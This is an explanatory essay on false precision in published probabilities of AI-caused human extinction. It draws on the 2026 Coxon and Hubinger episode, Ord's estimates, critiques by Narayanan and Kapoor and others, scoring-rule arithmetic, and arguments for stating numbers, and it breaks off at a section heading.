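# False precision in AI extinction probabilities and its cost to credibility

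## What an extinction probability is and what makes it look exact

An extinction probability is a stated chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, such as "10 percent within ten years". People who work on AI safety have exchanged such figures for years under the nickname p(doom). The nickname probably began in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Some people use it to mean the chance that everyone dies, while others include lesser catastrophes.

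One of these figures reached an enormous audience after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon gave a deadline but no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

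Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares that with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. By 10 September Fortune (2026) had put Coxon's post at over 150 million views. Hubinger's reply spread with it. The warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many people took the reply for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

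Nobody knows how much of this the number caused, but it is what people went on arguing about. Lichtenberg mostly credits the timing, since Americans had already turned against data centres that year, and points out that a post can spread widely just because of which accounts shared it first.

### Beliefs and frequencies

Most everyday percentages come from counting. A fair die shows a three one time in six, and anyone can check this by rolling one many times. A measured frequency like this needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events to count. Even some extinction risks have one. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article by a data scientist, describes how Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of large impacts on the moon to estimate the chance that an extinction-sized asteroid hits Earth in the next century. His estimate of about 1 in 300 million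 is shaky, but it is based on real impacts.

Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from AI by counting past cases, because as far as anyone knows, no machine has ever wiped out the species that built it. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly someone believes something. Believing something at 10 percent means being about as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Statisticians call this reading of probability Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, and it allows numbers for events that happen once or never.

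The best-known collection of such numbers is a table in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It gives Ord's personal estimates for the next hundred years: 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. The data scientist's article suggests reading numbers like these as a kind of ranking, where the order matters and the values don't. That undersells them. Somebody who believes 10 percent should take a bet that pays twenty to one, and somebody who believes 1 percent should refuse it, though both may have AI at the top of their list. (Collecting on this particular bet would be difficult.)

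A subjective probability can still have reasoning behind it. Ord explained the reasoning for the AI figure in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they did, Ord gave them an 80 percent chance of coming through the transition still in charge of their future. Multiplying the 50 percent by the remaining 20 percent gives the 10 percent figure. Both inputs are round guesses, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

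### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Arguments about extinction probabilities tend to confuse precision, which is how finely someone states a figure, with accuracy, which is how close the figure is to the truth. If one dinner guest texts "there at 7:43", another texts "eightish", and both arrive at 8:05, the first text was more precise but the second was more accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so measuring it takes many dinners and guests who say how sure they are. Suppose the first friend always adds "90 percent sure I'll make it by eight". If that friend arrives by eight on eighteen evenings out of twenty, the calibration is excellent. If it's ten out of twenty, the friend is badly overconfident, regardless of whether the texts give a time to the minute. One late arrival is weak evidence of poor calibration, because someone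 who is 90 percent sure should be wrong one time in ten.

Readers can see how precise an extinction probability is but cannot check its accuracy. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not show whether a forecast of 10 percent was better than one of one in a million, because both made survival the most likely outcome. Nor can the period be repeated to see how often extinction occurs. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which was to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

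A commenter on MichaelA's forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* proposed a partial workaround of testing a forecaster's calibration on other events and hoping that it carries over. The test would provide evidence about the forecaster, but we would still be guessing whether skill on questions that resolve next spring carries over to a question about extinction.

### How a figure comes to look exact

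False precision is stating a figure more finely than the evidence supports. Readers can't identify it from the digits alone. A friend who texts that they'll arrive at 7:43 has grounds for naming the exact minute if they are on a train with a reliable timetable, but not if they are still at home.

Decimals are the most obvious way to make a probability look exact. "16.7 percent" looks like a measurement, and a scientist who writes it would normally be claiming that the value lies between 16.65 and 16.75. A whole number that isn't round has a similar but subtler effect. People who are guessing tend to choose multiples of five, so "16 percent" suggests that somebody calculated it.

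Sometimes an extinction probability looks exact because someone calculated it, but calculating with guesses can add digits without adding knowledge. Ord multiplied guesses of 50 percent and 20 percent to get 10 percent. Had he guessed 55 and 17 percent instead, he would have got 9.35 percent, which has two decimal places but is based on no more knowledge than the original 10.

A round number can also look exact when it is given without a range. Such a figure is a point estimate, and a listener cannot tell whether "10 percent" means 9 to 11 or 1 to 50. Axios notes that inside an AI company 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as the odds of a crash on a plane they would refuse to board.

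Headlines sometimes turn a speaker's looser statement into a point estimate. Hubinger wrote "more than 10 percent", which sets a minimum but no maximum, so it fits 90 percent as well as 11. The next day Maxwell (2026) ran a story headlined *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, which dropped the "more than". The same could happen to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, because a headline could easily keep his number and omit his caveat. Harford quotes him calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

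### What happens to "one in six"

Ord's most quoted figure is his estimate of the total risk this century, from every source together, which he told Wiblin and colleagues was "about one in six". One sixth is 16.666... percent, so a writer who prefers percentages can turn this into "16 percent" or "16.7 percent". But each form gives a different impression of how precisely Ord knows the risk. The table treats each form as a figure rounded to its last digit (or, for "one in six", to the nearest whole number after "one in").

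| Form of the estimate | Range it suggests | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 15.4% to 18.2% | 2.8 |
| 17 percent | 16.5% to 17.5% | 1 |
| 16 percent | 15.5% to 16.5% | 1 |
| 16.7 percent | 16.65% to 16.75% | 0.1 |
| One in six, within a factor of three | 5.6% to 50% | 44 |

The last row uses Ord's own margin. In the caption to the book's table, which MichaelA's post reproduces, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower" and that readers should trust it only for the right order of magnitude. For an estimate of one in six, that gives a range from one in eighteen to one in two. Writing the estimate as "16.7 percent" implies a range more than 400 times narrower. The extra precision comes from dividing one by six and reflects no new information about the future.

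Converting one sixth to "16 percent" also introduces a rounding error. One sixth is about 16.7 percent, which rounds to 17 and falls outside the range that "16 percent" suggests. The converted figure looks more exact than the fraction but is slightly less accurate.

One in six is Ord's estimate for all existential risks, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also covers more than extinction, because Ord counts as existential any catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse or dystopia that people survive but never recover from. Someone who cites Ord for "a 16.7 percent chance that AI kills everyone" therefore misstates both the cause and the outcome, which is a larger error than adding a decimal place.

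Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI alone resembles Hubinger's, but the two estimates are for different events. Ord meant an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, while Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten, which is a much more alarming belief. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that people in these debates use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and credits Hubinger for at least spelling out "kill all humans". An estimate can give exact digits for a vaguely defined event, and rounding the digits doesn't make the definition any clearer.

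### Too many digits, or no figure at all

Critics of extinction probabilities make two separate charges, often together. One is that the figure has too many digits, or too narrow a range, for the evidence. The other is that the evidence doesn't warrant any figure.

MichaelA makes the first charge against Ord. The post seems to find the factor of three too narrow a margin of error, since MichaelA suspects that even the order of magnitude may be in doubt for a topic like this. MichaelA is still glad that Ord published the table, because it helps readers find where they disagree, and would like more people to publish their own estimates.

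Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, directs the second charge at Hubinger. Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. This argument would still apply if Hubinger had said "about a tenth" or "somewhere between 5 and 30 percent". Gold made it even though Hubinger's figure was already round and had no upper limit.

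So rounding answers only the first charge. A speaker who rounds 16.7 percent to "15 or 20" has at least begun to address MichaelA's sort of worry, but not Gold's. Showing that subjective probabilities for unprecedented events are legitimate still wouldn't justify the decimal place. In much of the quarrel over p(doom), one side argues about numbers in general while the other argues about a particular number.

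Both charges matter to speakers because they threaten credibility, which is how far listeners judge a speaker to be knowledgeable and trustworthy. A speaker can seem to have one quality without the other. Hubinger's job suggests knowledge, and Gold worries that journalists and the public hear "10%" from an alignment lead and assume it's an expert estimate. But the job also gave some listeners a reason for distrust, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. (Coxon, who left before any Anthropic equity vested, made a point of telling Axios so for its *Scoop* (2026) on the resignation.) An exact figure might make a speaker seem both better informed and less honest, or seem careful to one listener and absurd to another.

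People who fear that AI could end humanity, and who want others to listen, are given three main kinds of advice about stating a probability. The first is to give no number, because nothing supports one and listeners will mistake it for a measurement. The second is to give their number, because a phrase like "a real possibility" can mean anything from 1 to 60 percent, so nobody can tell what they believe. The third is to give a coarser number and say how confident they are that it's about right.

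## The case that the numbers are made up

The fullest case for giving no number comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024. They object to governments acting on AI extinction probabilities, which is a narrower objection than most later critics make. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or companies using such forecasts privately, and they largely agree with people who defend giving probabilities to one-off events.

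If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download because a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, it restricts people who may think that number is nonsense. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy owes those people a justification, so the forecaster has to have one to offer. Someone quoting odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't need one, because nobody has to take the bet. A forecaster could rely on past cases, a theory that people already trust, or their own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

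### No past cases and no tested theory

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. They have to choose what counts as similar, such as living in the same city or being the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that different choices might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. No country had left the euro when forecasters considered whether Greece would, but Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit could still be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency changes. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with forecasters' main uncertainties, which are whether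 anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

They also say that this is a difference of degree, and that no event has a single correct reference class. This weakens the premise. If reference classes get gradually worse between car crashes and extinction, estimates should get gradually vaguer, and the essay never identifies the point where they become worthless. A reader commenting under it proposed using meetings between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a reference class for humans meeting smarter machines. The suggestion isn't absurd, but it points to a high chance of conquest and a much lower chance of extinction, since descendants of the Aztecs still live in Mexico. It also assumes that the machines will act as a separate party with their own aims, which is much of what people dispute. Such a loose comparison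 can help someone think about the danger, but it doesn't give them a percentage.

A good enough theory can make up for missing cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, the detective puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them, and the man's behaviour is otherwise predictable. Asteroids come closest to this in real life. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to wreck farming worldwide.

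AI has nothing similar. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Even if their estimates were right, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could control such an AI.

### What a guess is worth

That leaves judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People who give extinction probabilities mostly accept the description. Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that takes extinction seriously, grants that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom).

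The dispute is over whether a guess is worth anything, and the essay settles that too quickly. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that risk scientists often recommend subjective probabilities where frequencies are inadequate, so a number can be subjective and still be respected in that field. The paper states these probabilities as ranges, such as 25 to 50 percent instead of 40 percent.

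Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case when they examine the reasons forecasters gave. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest where high and low estimates of AI extinction differed by a factor of at least 100, participants had to explain their estimates. Few used any quantitative model. One explanation was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any better than a reader's.

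### Why a good track record doesn't settle it

We often trust people who can't explain their judgements because they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies the same trust in forecasts of extinction. If someone with a brilliant record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe them, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is mathematical and depends on how forecasting contests score predictions.

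The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. On both measures, scores closer to zero are better.

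Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always knows the true probability and states it. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. How many questions would each have to answer before F, the better forecaster, had a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G?

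G's habit barely worsens G's score. When G gives 1 percent to something that was never going to happen, the Brier penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the logarithmic penalty is about 0.01. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, so F's average lead over all the questions is a hundred times smaller still. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, the orders of magnitude are:

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
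|---|---|---|
| F's lead on questions below the floor | ε = 0.01 | ε² = 0.0001 |
| F's lead averaged over all questions | ε² = 0.0001 | ε³ = 0.000001 |
| Questions needed to see it | 1/ε⁴ = 100 million | 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion |

The last row allows for luck. Scores on individual questions have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions typically strays from its true value by about √(0.1/N). F's lead is visible only once that quantity is much smaller than the lead, which means that N has to grow with the inverse square of the lead. (These figures leave out constant factors. Putting them back gives roughly two billion and two trillion, which only helps the argument.)

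Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. Their example mixes G's overestimates with thousands of questions on which G is perfect, and because F and G answer different questions, luck on those questions hides the difference between them. Someone who suspected G of overestimating would look only at the times G said 1 percent. If there were 300 such forecasts and none of the events had occurred, G's estimates would look too high, because 300 independent events with a real 1 percent chance would all fail to happen only about 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who kept giving 10 percent to near-impossible events would look bad after about thirty forecasts. The mathematics therefore matters for choosing between 1 percent and one in a million, but much less for judging Hubinger's figure.

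But the 300 questions would have to be about things like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and a forecaster could do well on all of them and still be badly wrong about AI. Harford describes an attempt to narrow this gap, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The system puts the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. Nobody has shown that forecasters who are accurate about those are also accurate about the largest ones, but that inference is less of a stretch than one from accuracy about elections.

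Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses run high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high guesses, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster therefore does better by leaning towards the top of their range.

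This last point is less damaging than it sounds, because the higher possibility should dominate the estimate. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should say about half a percent, which is the average of the two and the fair price for a bet. The selection of people could bias estimates in either direction, since those most afraid of AI may refuse to build it, and those who own shares in AI companies have a reason to think well of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that underestimates are possible too, but set them aside because the people calling for restrictions are the ones citing high estimates.

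### From fear to number and back

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an extinction probability is useful to officials even as a rough signal that experts are worried. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep that label for people about a thousand times less worried, which would mean a p(doom) of about 0.015 percent.

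They argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers that look precise, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather drop the numbers. They disagree with the content of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but admire its bluntness. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and gave no probability.

Khan's remark shows the second half of this process, since 15 percent evidently felt small to her and enormous to the experts. But they were bewildered only because she gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they would probably have assumed she agreed with the other optimists.

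Another reader of the essay raised a problem that would affect even a well-founded number. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, it can start from the chance of a collision if nobody does anything. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human action, and companies routinely make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that works. Two people may both say 10 percent when one expects an international treaty and the other expects almost no restraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how such a catastrophe might unfold, accepts that a single extinction probability can be informative if the time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are all clear.

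Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people multiplying these probabilities by the number of lives at stake. In a cost-benefit analysis, a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, which would justify enormous spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. At 0.01 percent, the same calculation gives 800,000. The result is no more reliable than the guessed probability, but the arithmetic makes it look rigorous. Those who also count every person who might ever be born get a loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

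Even careful people readily multiply a small probability by the world's population. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why a mathematician who is unsure about the danger agreed to advise a new AI safety institute. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians can cut the risk by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The 0.1 percent is only a hypothetical. Still, a cut a thousand times smaller would save an expected eight thousand or so lives, and nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth.

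Guesses also appear in formal models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds scenarios of growth and extinction, takes p(doom) estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. It calls its scenarios illustrative, but it cites Ord's "one in six" as a 16.7 percent probability of human extinction.

### Numbers the world can correct

If someone puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent and humanity survives, they can point out that they gave survival a 70 percent chance. This is the central objection to p(doom) in Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which argues that a useful probability is one that evidence can correct. The essay contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could redo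 his sums, and if he had doubled the figure, anyone who checked the registers would have found the mistake.

A single rain forecast would fail that test too, since a 30 percent chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The essay answers that outcomes over hundreds of forecasts can still correct a forecaster's calibration, but an extinction probability is not part of any such series.

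A Cosmos Institute essay cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem remains even when a probability only reports a degree of belief. Before settling on a degree of belief, a person has to decide what sort of event AI extinction is. They could treat it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. If one of these numbers turned out to be right, it would be right by luck. The essay calls this a "Gettier probability", after the philosopher Edmund Gettier's examples of justified beliefs that are true only by accident.

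The essay also accuses people of calling p(doom) a rough shorthand when a critic objects, then using it in expected-value calculations when there is money to allocate. On its account, the shorthand would be acceptable if people stopped multiplying it. This complaint seems fair, and it is more practical than objections about the meaning of probability.

Events can correct part of an extinction estimate, which weakens the essay's objection that these numbers can't be corrected. Ord's 10 percent is the product of two guesses, a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control. If such machines arrive, the first guess becomes 100 percent and the estimate doubles. The objection does hold for the second guess. During COVID, researchers could put hospital figures into models and test the results against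 later deaths, but no model connects a laboratory finding about deceptive AI to the survival of humanity. The essay recommends that safety researchers publish the laboratory findings and leave out the extinction figure.

### Borrowed authority

The critics who answered Hubinger in September 2026 were more concerned with what the public hears. Gold argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology, so listeners could reasonably assume that their numbers were based on evidence. Gold accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing them in public.

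Gold also points out that Hubinger left college only in 2019. This is the weaker part of the argument, since Hinton has decades more experience and gives about the same figure. But Hinton calls such figures wild guesses, which suggests that more experience doesn't provide the missing evidence either.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the public has to rely on a famous expert's reputation because there is no method behind the number to trust. Shendruk also rejects averaging many experts' estimates as a remedy, because the average of baseless numbers is still baseless. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake they share, and nobody can tell which kind they are dealing with without outcomes to compare the estimates against.

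Agreement among estimates isn't good evidence that they are right, either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models gave a median estimate of 10.0 percent for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Researchers' answers in an earlier survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models were presumably trained on many of the same famous estimates, so their agreement may only reflect which number people repeat most.

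In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill recalls running into a packed university computer lab as a student and shouting that a virus was spreading. People yanked out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they took it back. Cantrill argues that experts should be most careful when raising an alarm, because the public can't check what they say about technology and has to trust them, and that anyone who makes an extraordinary claim has to produce extraordinary evidence for it.

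A follow-up, The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), asks what these experts are experts in. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Cantrill attributes this to Hinton not knowing what radiologists do all day. A catastrophe involves many fields, and someone who understands language models may know little about viruses or power grids. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar point about engineered superviruses. AI researchers haven't answered the biological question of whether anyone could make one that kills everybody.

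Cantrill prefers a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which consulted 11 of its own specialists on subjects such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The researchers deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop, and asked what an AI would need to be able to do in each extinction scenario. That is a sensible way to study the routes to extinction, but it can't replace or refute Hubinger's number. The probability also depends on whether AI will acquire those abilities, which biologists aren't well placed to predict.

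Several of these critics kept the 10 percent figure but changed other parts of the claim. Shendruk moved Hubinger's deadline from ten years away to 2030. Cantrill attributed the figure to Coxon, who had given no percentage. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, wrote that Hubinger "confidently declared" it, but Hubinger had introduced it with "I personally think". Wright also notes that Hubinger once put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80 percent. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the older one covered more than extinction and wasn't limited to the next ten years.

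### What the forecast is for

Even an accurate probability might be no use. Harford retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners also needed to know that customers would want much of that power in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of extinction would still have to work out how extinction might happen and what would prevent it.

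Harford suspects that people make many predictions to make conversation, get attention or build a reputation. Louis XI of France once planned to execute his astrologer, and asked the man to predict his own death. To save himself, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king.

Wright sees a similar self-interest in AI executives who give a probability of apocalypse and then argue that their own company should build superintelligence because it is coming anyway. That may be a good reason to distrust the executives, but it isn't evidence that their probabilities are too high.

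### Low numbers need evidence too

Readers commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor invite this objection by advising governments against restricting AI development and calling such policies unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). The claim about x-risk doesn't contradict the rest of their argument, because someone can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. But it is still a prediction about an unprecedented event, and they leave the supporting argument to a later instalment.

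*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) also depends on a forecast. It assures readers that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. The near deadline makes that claim easier to defend, and Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But to extend that finding to 2030, Marcus has to predict what AI will be able to do in four years, which is the kind of forecast that critics of p(doom) distrust.

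The investor Marc Andreessen puts the risk at 0 percent, which is hard to defend. Under Bayes' rule, a new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor for the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who really believed 0 percent would therefore have to go on believing it whatever AI did next. Cosmos Institute calls the estimate a logical impossibility, which isn't quite right, since certainty is not contradictory.

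Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice avoids most of these difficulties. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Cosmos Institute observes that governments already prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, and suggests that they fund several approaches at once and prefer cheap, reversible steps. Narayanan and Kapoor published another essay after Hubinger's post. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), the essay didn't address the 10 percent directly. It argued for layers of defence, including human oversight of AI systems, AI tools that help organisations block attacks, and plans for restoring infrastructure afterwards.

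Measures like these are worth having whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. But a worldwide halt to AI development would be absurd at one in a million and hard to argue against at 30 percent, so anyone deciding for or against a halt relies on some view of the odds, even if they never state it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would restrict people's freedom, so for them ignorance about the odds counts against a halt, while someone who puts the burden on the companies building the technology will see it as a reason to stop.

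## The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of stating extinction probabilities reply that people who avoid numbers are also guessing, and that avoiding numbers makes their guesses harder to examine. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), an essay about giving odds on events that happen once or never, such as a particular president's impeachment or the end of humanity.

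### Words that hide disagreement

Alexander imagines an expert who has studied every planned rocket and reports that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. Nobody would accuse the expert of making this up. But people are also very unlikely to reach Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. It's easier to say "about 5 percent" for Mars than to find a stronger phrase for each of the others and teach listeners what all the phrases mean.

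People who use such phrases professionally don't always agree on what they mean either. In March 1951, a US intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the intelligence official Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department planner asked a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 percent, and the planner had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80. The office had produced 28 such reports before this one, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on those.

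Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to see how far they agreed on what words like "probably" mean. Among the analysts, 90 percent placed "probably" within ten percentage points of the most common answer, which was 75 percent. Only 49 percent were that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility", and their answers mostly ranged from 25 to 95 percent. For "could", the word Coxon used about AI killing everyone, the share was 60 percent.

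Some words work well, and Kent's remedy was to define a few of them. His chart had five bands, from "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7 percent, give or take 5). But most of the argument about extinction is about probabilities at the bottom of this chart. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies would count as "almost certainly not", which is not what Hubinger wanted to convey, and one in a million would have no label. Kent noticed that calling a 30 percent chance "improbable" makes an important danger sound too remote, which is a milder version of the same problem.

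Sceptics also need numbers, because words like "negligible" are ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but one reader may take that to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups could honestly have said that catastrophe was possible but unlikely, which would have hidden a more than 160-fold difference between their estimates.

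### A number is not a claim to knowledge

Alexander uses an example of three coins to answer critics who say that giving a percentage implies expertise. The first coin is fair. The second is biased, but you don't know which way. The third might actually be an election whose two outcomes somebody has secretly labelled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50 percent in all three cases, although you know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the third. On this view, a probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

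Alexander then says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50 percent. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks this starting point, which does seem wrong. Giving equal probability to "extinction" and "no extinction" puts extinction at 50 percent, but dividing "no extinction" into "survival under AI control" and "survival with humans in charge" lowers it to 33 percent. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to choose one list over the other.

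But Alexander's defence doesn't depend on the 50 percent, because nobody is completely ignorant about AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low number, but AI is more worrying than a new way of cracking walnuts, which suggests a higher one. Alexander thinks people should weigh such considerations and report the number they reach. That seems reasonable, but he gives no method for deciding how much each consideration should change the estimate, so two careful people could end up at 0.1 and 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this and still say that neither number is a good enough reason to restrict anyone else.

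Alexander also rejects the complaint that people quote probabilities instead of reasoning. He argues that reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent is like reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. Either report is evidence that someone knowledgeable has found some arguments convincing, though it isn't an argument itself. The comparison is weakened by the fact that AI researchers agree less than climatologists do. Estimates run from 0 to 100 percent, so you can find a knowledgeable person who supports almost any number.

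### Holding a forecaster to a number

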